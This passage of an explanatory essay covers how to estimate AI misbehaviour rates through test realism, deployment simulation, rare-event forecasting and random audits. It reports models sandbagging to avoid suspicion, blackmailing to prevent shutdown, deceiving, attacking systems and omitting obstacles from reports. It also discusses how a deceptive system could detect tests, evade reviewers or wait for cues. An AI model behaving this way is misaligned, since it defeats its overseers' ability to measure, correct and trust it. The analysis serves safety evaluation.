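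In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The two opposite versions remove that ambiguity by putting the grader and the leadership in conflict. The researchers also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

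This result comes mainly from programming tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training, so it does not give a rate for any released model. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break fewer promises than it had before, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. But a side effect common to both sets would not explain why the two copies differed, or why that difference grew.

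A model that seeks its grader's approval could violate independence from observation without a long-term plan. It would behave well in tests where it thought good behaviour earned a high score, and those results would reveal little about how it behaves when it expects no grader. Such a model might also do well in tests designed to detect approval-seeking. In some examples from Højmark and colleagues, models recognised that a choice between siding with the grader and siding with the user was a test, and they sided with the user because they thought the graders wanted that. The researchers used training documents partly to avoid this problem.

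### Hidden aims and the sceptics' case

Most of this behaviour can be explained without a hidden aim. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer while trying to complete its task. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, it asked about a specific action in 82% of runs, and in 44% it took an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Taking that reply as approval was bad conduct, but a system with a secret plan would have little reason to ask for permission.

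Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card describing a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious if anyone checked. The model was clearly acting to avoid detection, though possibly only to get a good result on that task. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This could be an attempt to look successful, but careless reporting would produce the same omissions.

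Summerfield and colleagues at the UK institute warned in 2025 against reading too much into such cases. They argued that research on AI scheming often relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. They compared this work to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, misinterpreted anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

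In a well-known Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair unless he cancelled a plan to shut it down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains, however, that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. The lead author defended the experiment as a deliberately shocking demonstration of what the risks look like. That is a reasonable purpose, but we cannot infer from the result how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

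The 2026 studies address part of this criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues compared several models and varied how much evidence the models had that the maintainer was real. Højmark and colleagues used opposite conditions and tested their method on models with known preferences. But the institute's conclusions rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their actions, and AI judges classified much of the behaviour. The researchers also lacked detailed information about how the companies had trained the models, so their explanation of motivated reasoning is a hypothesis.

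The institute also designed its exercises to bring out misconduct. The exercises put models in difficult hacking tasks after many failed attempts, with the companies' safeguards off. Mythos 5's 60% attack rate applies to those conditions. To estimate how often the model would attack in ordinary use, researchers would need to know how often such conditions arise there and how the model behaves in the far more common tasks that are not designed to tempt it.

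## Estimating AI misbehaviour rates from realistic samples of use

To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work, a developer needs a representative sample of that work. The large AI companies have one in their records of millions of real conversations. If they test a new model on messages that real users sent, the tests contain roughly the right mix of situations and give even a deceptive model little evidence that it is being tested. An ordinary failure count would then become informative again. This is the best argument for applying failure statistics to AI systems.

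### Replaying real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI tried this on the company's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
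4. Have an AI grader count each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

The last step lets a developer find out whether its forecasts are wrong, and most safety tests have no equivalent. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started using the method alongside its other pre-release checks.

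The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe much of ChatGPT's use but not all.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results. For earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

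### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content use difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In the safety report for a later model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. They were also a poor guide to whether a problem was growing or shrinking. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%), about the number expected by chance.

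The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, and across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible forecast would put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, GPT-5.2.

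Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, and overall it did not. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11. Those are the cases in which a forecast is most useful, though a developer cannot know beforehand which they will be. Here are five of the results, per 100,000 replies:

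| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Its worst is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

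To find the source of the forecast errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to it. Because the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that responded differently. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the mismatch they think was mainly responsible.

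Nobody suspects GPT-5.4 of recognising the simulation and hiding its calculator hacking, yet an accidental difference that seemed unimportant made the forecast miss about 19 in 20 cases. A model that responded to such differences systematically could make a forecast just as wrong about behaviour that matters much more.

The search for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested less. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but the researchers know of no other new kind of misbehaviour from this period. A similar search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. If a new misbehaviour had occurred in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, the sample should have contained about 20 examples, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The researchers could therefore rule out any new misbehaviour more common than this, provided that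 their search detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as either real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to write a file called "solution.py".

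They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it might be in an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone would check or grade the model's work appeared in 62% to 76% of the test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. For simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real conversations.

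Even when the averages are similar, a model might be able to tell simulated use from real use if it could compare them directly. The researchers made that comparison for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which is especially hard to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so another AI model made up the tools' responses.

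The researchers then gave a detector the real and simulated continuations of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools a record of the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. This raised the figure to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. However, the detector was GPT-5.4, and the model in the simulation was the newer GPT-5.5, which may detect cues that GPT-5.4 misses.

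Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. The OpenAI team tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were with much older models.

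Testers still have to invent scenarios for dangerous situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. Many use Petri, a tool in which one AI model makes up a scenario and plays both the user and the computer systems for the model under test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026) made these scenarios more convincing by having a copy of the tested model criticise whatever looked artificial before each step, then choose the most realistic of several revised versions.

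To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one invented session and one real one, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the invented one half the time. The rate at which models chose the invented session rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In programming scenarios, running Sonnet 4.6 inside the real Claude Code software raised its rate from 9% to 21%, and combining the two techniques worked best for every model. Despite these improvements, all the rates are far below 50%, and the more capable models are the hardest to fool.

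The method also relies on the tested model to give honest criticism. A deceptive model could approve a scenario that it still recognised as a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes such collusion possible, but report no sign of it.

In more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more and GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful tasks hidden in routine work that it would have refused if asked bluntly. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misconduct had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios seldom contained the extreme situations that provoked it. An artificial scenario can therefore give the wrong rate even if the model never suspects it is being tested.

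### How many clean results a claim needs

If a model really cannot recognise its tests, the remaining question is how many of them a claim requires. Kaur works this out for an evaluator who must decide between two possible harm rates, p and half of p. Each clean result is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so n of them multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

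Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and considers the two rates equally likely before testing. The regulator should approve the model only when the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1 in 100. If p is 1%, each clean result multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, and it takes 915 of them to get there. The number grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

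| Higher harm rate | Clean results needed to cut its odds 100-fold | Tests needed to leave a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The eight published test sets that Kaur reviewed contain at most 2,100 prompts each. AdvBench, with 520, is quite informative about common harms. If p is 1%, a result with no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. But a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run, which is too few for the last row of the table. OpenAI's 700,000 graded conversations suggest that this limit is too low for a company that can use its own traffic and an AI grader, though even 700,000 is fewer than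 the 921,028 that the last row requires.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that records only whether a model failed doesn't show how close it came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given request produces the harmful behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Developers can measure this probability for each test request and see how the highest values grow as they test more requests.

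Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives the forecast:

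| One request in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 requests, probably without seeing a failure, could therefore expect the riskiest of a million requests to cause a failure about one time in 15.

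In experiments on Claude models, researchers used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, which is accurate enough to be useful for a failure that no test has produced. But each forecast depends on the ten highest test results, so luck affects it a lot. The researchers also checked the method only on deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source.

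To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found an efficient way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. A reply that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. With only 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

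Testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each 10,000 times. Rephrasing can also change the result. For Phi-4, another small model, rewording a request for ways to spread xenophobia, without trying to trick the model, raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

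A later test of the forecasting method was less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for all eleven models tested.

They illustrate this kind of error with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the attacks are ordinary, but 0.32% use text that a computer has optimised to break this particular model. A test with 44 attacks will usually include none of the optimised ones, while a deployment with 891 will usually include at least one. The forecast follows the trend among ordinary attacks, which provides no information about the optimised ones.

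Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained the model until forecasts from small samples became accurate, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. However, the training data included optimised attacks, so a developer would already have to know about the rare kind of input.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A tester might keep the worst tenth of a model's replies, search for similar prompts that produce even worse ones, and keep the worst tenth again. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, sometimes with only 200 queries. However, their prompts come from an artificial mix,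 and they warn that their results do not estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

All these methods depend on a link between the failures testers can observe and the ones they want to predict. A model that gives slightly unsafe answers to many requests probably gives very unsafe answers to a few. A deceptive model may not follow that pattern. If it behaves perfectly until it finds a particular cue, its replies to requests without the cue contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

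### What past conversations leave out

Even a perfect replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Over a billion conversations, that failure would happen about 100 times. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, but that helps only if someone can identify those conversations.

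Past conversations also reflect what people asked of older models. A new model may have tools its predecessor lacked, and users will give it work that nobody would have attempted before. Within the GPT-5 series, differences between old and new conversations caused only modest errors. The researchers caution that this doesn't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

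The counts also depend on the grader, which for some behaviours has to read the model's reasoning. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader in their WildChat experiment, the average error for such behaviours grew from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. The greater danger is that future models may leave evidence of misbehaviour out of their reasoning. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release would not reveal this, because the same grader would miss the same misbehaviour both times. Both figures would be close to zero, and the method would appear to have worked.

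The hardest case is a model that waits for clear evidence that a task is real before misbehaving, as the coding assistant did in the model of partial clues. Replaying real conversations exposes such a model if that evidence was already common in them, because a large enough sample would include it. But suppose a programming assistant writes insecure code only when it sees a software version that came out after its own release. No earlier session mentions that version, so replaying ten million of them would reveal no more than replaying ten thousand. OpenAI's comparison after release could catch this, but only after users had received the insecure code, and only if the grader recognised the security holes.

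## What random checks and incident counts can still bound

A developer who replays old conversations has to imitate real use, and a deceptive system may notice the imitation. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the real work the system has finished. Waiting to misbehave until a task seems real doesn't protect the system from this check, because every task in the sample is real.

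### Selecting cases at random

The calculations for taxis and flight software assume a model of how failures arise, such as a constant chance of failure in every mile. Statisticians call this model-based inference, and its conclusions may be wrong if the model is wrong. In design-based inference, the checker picks at random which cases to examine, and so knows each case's chance of being examined without assuming anything about how failures arise.

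Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) made the classic argument for random sampling. Its main example of deliberate selection came from Italy, where the statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep a representative part of the 1921 census because the original forms were due to be destroyed. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages for seven characteristics, including the birth rate, but it often matched the averages for other characteristics poorly.

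Gini and Galvani's method assumed a straight-line relationship between the characteristics they had matched and whatever they wanted to estimate. Neyman plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from straight. He objected that nobody could test such an assumption without an extensive enquiry, which a sample is supposed to avoid. With random selection, a statistician can limit how often the stated margins of error will be wrong "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

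Random sampling can still bound the rate of harmful acts when the system is deceptive. Suppose a system completes 1,000,000 tasks and does something harmful in 300 of them. An auditor then draws 10,000 tasks at random. The chance of missing all 300 is about 5%, regardless of when the system did them or whether its copies coordinated. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, and would have recognised any harmful act in the sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 300 of the million tasks (0.03%) were harmful. If the system can recognise each check, 10,000 clean results are consistent with any rate from 0 to 99%.

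The auditor does not have to assume a stable failure rate or independent trials, and drawing tasks at random makes the sample representative of the operational profile. But the result covers only the million tasks the sample came from. For the next million, the auditor must draw a new sample or assume that the system will not change.

### Keeping the selection hidden

Random selection works against a hostile system only if it cannot tell, before or while it acts, which cases the auditor will check. Hospital staff knew when inspectors were in the building, and firms near air-quality monitors could look up the sampling dates in advance.

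Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025) point out in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* that ordinary surveys rely on a similar condition. In their example, a researcher puts a list of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia in random order and asks the first three how many members they had. To estimate the average for all ten, the researcher has to assume that a group's answer does not depend on which other groups take part or on who answers first. Aronow and colleagues call this a strong assumption that people often take for granted. A safety auditor must also assume that the system would have acted the same way in the unchecked cases if the auditor had chosen those instead.

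Checking finished work makes that assumption reasonable, provided the system cannot predict the random draw or alter its records afterwards. The auditor need not hide how many cases they will check. *Inspection Games*, a survey of mathematical models of inspection, discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. Knowing that an auditor will check 1% of their work may deter someone from cheating, but it doesn't tell them which 1% will be checked.

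### The chance of catching a bad act

Let s be the share of cases that the auditor checks, and let d be the detection probability, which here is the chance that the auditor recognises a bad act after selecting it. Each bad act then has a chance sd of being caught and 1 − sd of escaping. If the system commits m bad acts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − sd)^m

This table gives the result when the auditor checks 1% of cases:

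| Bad acts | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 29% | 7% |
| 299 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

Halving d has the same effect as halving the number of checks. With d = 0.5, the system has to commit 139 bad acts, rather than 69, before the auditor has an even chance of catching one, and 598 before the chance reaches 95%. A system that continued until caught would commit 1/(sd) bad acts on average, which is 100 if d is 1 and 200 if d is 0.5. It would commit more if the auditor took weeks to do the checks.

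A detection probability of 0.5 can describe two very different auditors. Suppose each checks 299 randomly selected actions from a system whose actions are bad 1% of the time. An auditor with an even chance of recognising each bad act, independently of the others, catches at least one with 78% probability. An auditor with an even chance of recognising either every bad act of this kind or none catches at least one with 47.5% probability, which can't exceed 50% however many bad acts the system commits. Random selection prevents relationships between bad acts from skewing the result, but it doesn't correct mistakes that affect every check.

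The relevant d is also the one for the acts the system would choose, and it may be much lower than the average for bad acts in general. Inspectors in other fields treat detection as a separate quantity too. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the international standard for inspecting shipments of plants, lists "efficacy of detection" alongside sample size.

### Sampling against a hostile operator

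The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used random sampling to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its methods allow for operators who falsify records and hide what is missing. The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), gives this basic formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in the group, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items someone would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of concern. This formula is the previous one solved for the checking rate, assuming perfect detection. The rate s is n/N, and the number of bad acts m is D.

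For plutonium, the amount of concern is 8 kilograms, roughly the quantity at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. Take a store of 400 containers that should each hold 2 kilograms. The number that inspectors must sample to have at least a 90% chance of selecting one with material missing depends on how the thief takes the 8 kilograms:

| Taken from each affected container | Containers affected | Containers to check | What inspectors must notice |
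|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 176 | An empty container |
| 1 kg | 8 | 101 | Half the contents missing |
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 12 | 5% of the contents missing |

If a thief takes a little from many containers, a random check will probably select one of them, but the small loss can look like measurement error. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, from quick tests that detect an empty container to precise measurements that detect a slight shortage. It commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, which would require 22, 64 or 176 checks if someone had emptied four containers.

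According to the glossary, the real chance of detection may be below the chosen level, because a measurement can miss a defect in an item that inspectors selected. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested the standard assumption that all defects are equal and found that the effectiveness of measurements for partial losses was considerably more complicated.

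An operator can also prepare for an inspection. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. The agency can counter borrowing by inspecting both plants at once, and it uses seals and cameras to track material between visits.

Another response is to make operators commit to a declaration before they know whether anyone will check it. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant. Each day, before knowing whether an inspection would follow, staff entered the contents of newly arrived uranium cylinders and newly finished fuel assemblies into a computer "mailbox". An operator who had made a false declaration could not have corrected it after learning of a visit. The approach also requires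 items to stay available for checking for an agreed time. Inspectors arrived at short notice eight times and measured a selection of both kinds of item. The trial showed that the procedure was practical at a large plant, but not how often it would catch a real diversion.

All of this covers only the material on the inspectors' list. In the 1990s, the agency began to strengthen its system after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found at undeclared locations in some countries it was already inspecting. Even thorough sampling of the declared stores would not have revealed these places. The agency now also looks for traces of undeclared work, for example by wiping surfaces and analysing the particles. A software auditor faces the same limit if the system can act without leaving an entry in the records the auditor samples.

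### A single irreversible act

Random checks are good at catching harm that a system repeats, but they offer little protection against a single harmful act. The dishonest bookkeeper who waits for a large account, for example, needs to steal only once. With s = 1%, such an act escapes detection 99% of the time, even if an auditor who checked it would certainly recognise it. If the thief could get all 8 kilograms from one container, the IAEA's formula would require inspectors to check 360 of the 400 containers for a 90% chance of selecting that one.

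Even a successful check may come too late to prevent harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its deadlines for detecting a theft on how long it would take to turn the stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power stations. An inspection every few months might catch a uranium theft in time to stop the bomb, but would probably catch a theft of plutonium metal too late. No later check can prevent immediate harm, such as software deleting the only copy of a database.

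An auditor can put the cases where one bad act would be disastrous in their own group and check every one. This extends a method Neyman recommended, which divides a population into groups, called strata, and samples each at random. He also showed that a survey gains precision by sampling more heavily from the strata where values vary most.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 1,000,000 tasks could do irreversible harm. The auditor could use 2,000 of the 10,000 checks to review those tasks before they take effect, and use the other 8,000 on a random sample of the remaining tasks. The checking rate for ordinary tasks falls only from 1% to 0.8%, and the number of bad acts needed for a 95% chance of detection rises from 299 to 373. For a dangerous task, the chance of catching a bad act rises a hundredfold, from 0.01 × d to d.

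That is a large gain for little extra effort, but the auditor has to know in advance which tasks are dangerous, and the protection no longer comes from random selection. If a check has only a 0.5 chance of catching a well-disguised act (d = 0.5), the system's first attempt has an even chance of succeeding even when every task is checked.

### When nobody reports an incident

Companies and regulators often rely on reports of incidents in ordinary use, without drawing a random sample. What they record is the true rate multiplied by the detection probability, which for incident reports is the chance that anyone notices the failure and reports it as one. If a system completes n tasks and nobody reports a failure, the rule of three limits only this product:

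failure rate × detection probability < 3/n

After a million tasks without a report, the rate of failures that people notice and report is below about 3 per million. If people notice every failure, the total failure rate is also below about 3 per million. If they notice one in ten, it could be as high as 30 per million, and if they notice one in a thousand, 3,000 per million. If they might notice none, the absence of reports puts no limit on the total rate.

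Serious car crashes are almost always detected, but hidden security holes may be very unlikely to be found. The number of reports can also change when the failure rate hasn't. If better monitoring raises a company's detection rate from 10% to 40%, the company will record four times as many incidents from an unchanged system. Reports may also fall because a system has become better at hiding its failures.

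Even a random sample can produce a large underestimate if examiners miss much of what they are looking for, as tax audits show. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates evasion partly from random audits. Taxpayers file their returns before they know whether they will be audited, so the selection is sound. But according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adjusting for what examiners miss raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, examiners find only about half of it. GAO also notes that the IRS has not analysed why they miss the rest.

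The share of evasion that random audits miss probably differs between taxpayers. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared random audits with enforcement campaigns that had exposed particular kinds of evasion. They found that the random audits missed sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. According to UNC Tax Center's *New Research Suggests IRS Underestimates Tax Evasion by Wealthiest Filers*, the traditional estimates were based on the assumption that auditors either find almost all evasion, after an adjustment for their skill, or miss it equally across taxpayers. Under that assumption, evasion appeared to fall sharply among the very richest.

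In the 2021 version of the paper, Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their income, compared with 7% for the bottom half. They attributed about 6 percentage points of the top group's figure to sophisticated evasion that the audits had not detected. In their model, people can pay a fixed cost to conceal evasion better, and the rich are more likely to do so partly because the IRS audits them more often.

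More checking can therefore lower the chance of catching a bad act. If an auditor doubles the checking rate from 1% to 2%, and the system responds by switching to a method that reduces d from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of catching each bad act falls from 0.5% to 0.2%. The auditor would record fewer bad acts and might mistake this for an improvement.

### Estimating what reviewers miss

These bounds depend on d, so auditors try to measure it, for example by secretly adding known bad cases to the work that reviewers check. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted cases, their detection probability is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. If they also find 12 genuine bad acts, the sample probably contains about 15. If they find none in a random 1% sample, the auditor can cautiously use the low end of the interval, 71%, which raises the limit on bad acts in the whole population from about 300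 under perfect detection to about 420.

Another method uses two reviewers who check the same cases separately. Say that Anna finds 40 bad acts, Ben finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Anna found 24 of Ben's 30, or 80%. If Ben's list is a fair sample of all the bad acts, Anna's 40 are about 80% of the total, which must be about 50. In general,

total ≈ (found by Anna × found by Ben) / found by both

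Together the two reviewers found 46 errors, so about four remain undetected. Neither reviewer needs to know the right answer in advance, which makes the method attractive when nobody can plant realistic errors.

The IRS made a comparison of this kind after a 1976 study in which auditors examined tax returns without seeing the documents that third parties send to the IRS about people's income. The IRS later compared those documents with the audits and found that the auditors had missed $2.28 of unreported income for every $1.00 they detected, which means they found about 30% of it. The IRS then began multiplying the income that auditors detect without such documents to account for what they miss. This is better than assuming that auditors find everything, but the study could measure detection only for income that a third party had reported. Other income may well be harder to find.

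Both methods can fail badly against a system that hides some acts better than others. If there were 50 more bad acts besides the original 50, and neither Anna nor Ben could recognise them, their lists would not change and they would still estimate a total of 50 when the truth was 100. The error can be large even if no act is perfectly hidden. Suppose there are 200 bad acts, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 100 easy ones and 10% of the 100 hard ones. Each should find 100 in all, and 82 should be on both lists. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122, which is far below 200. In the 1986 experiment with 27 programs, separately written programs similarly tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

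Planted errors measure how well reviewers find the kinds of errors people think to plant. A system that can recognise the planted cases may learn from them what the reviewers look for, and then do harm in some other way. If the same system also helps with the reviewing, it can report every planted case and pass over the real ones. The reviewers might then measure a detection probability of 80% when the figure for real bad acts was 5%. With 1% of cases checked, they would believe they had a 91% chance of catching at least one of 299 bad acts, when the true chance was 14%.

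These estimates are still useful against carelessness and ordinary faults. An auditor can make them harder to defeat by basing planted cases on real incidents, changing those cases often, and choosing reviewers who look for different kinds of evidence. The IRS used different kinds of evidence when it compared audits with third-party records. But if the system may be deceptive, the auditor should treat the measured d as an upper estimate.

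### What one confirmed incident can establish

A clean record can lower the upper limit on a failure rate but can never show that the rate is zero, while one confirmed failure shows that it isn't. If investigators establish that a system deliberately hid a harmful act, they rule out the explanation that it was sound. In the earlier example with three explanations, the probability of deception was still 7.7% after a million clean tests, but one confirmed case of deliberate concealment would have shown that the system was deceptive.

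Confirmation is rarely perfect. Suppose investigators would be 100 times as likely to reach this verdict about a deceptive system as about a sound one. The odds of deception then rise from 1:12 to 100:12, a probability of about 89%. This is a much larger change than any number of clean tests could produce, but it depends on careful investigation. An auditor with a false-alarm rate of 1% will get about ten false alarms from 1,000 innocent cases. The IAEA therefore treats a broken seal or an odd camera recording as a reason to measure the material again, since neither proves that anyone has taken it.

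How much we can infer about frequency from an incident depends on how it was found. If an auditor finds one bad act in a random 1% sample of a million tasks, the best estimate is about 100 in total, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 560. With d = 0.5, all these figures double. We can't make such an estimate from an incident that someone happens to notice. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute discovered the July 2026 attack because of unusual data transfers, and nobody can calculate from that how many attacks would have caused none.

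Even a single incident found by luck can improve later checks. Investigators can work out how the system hid what it did, then search old records for the same method. This makes both past and future acts of that kind easier to detect, as long as the records have been kept where the system cannot change them.
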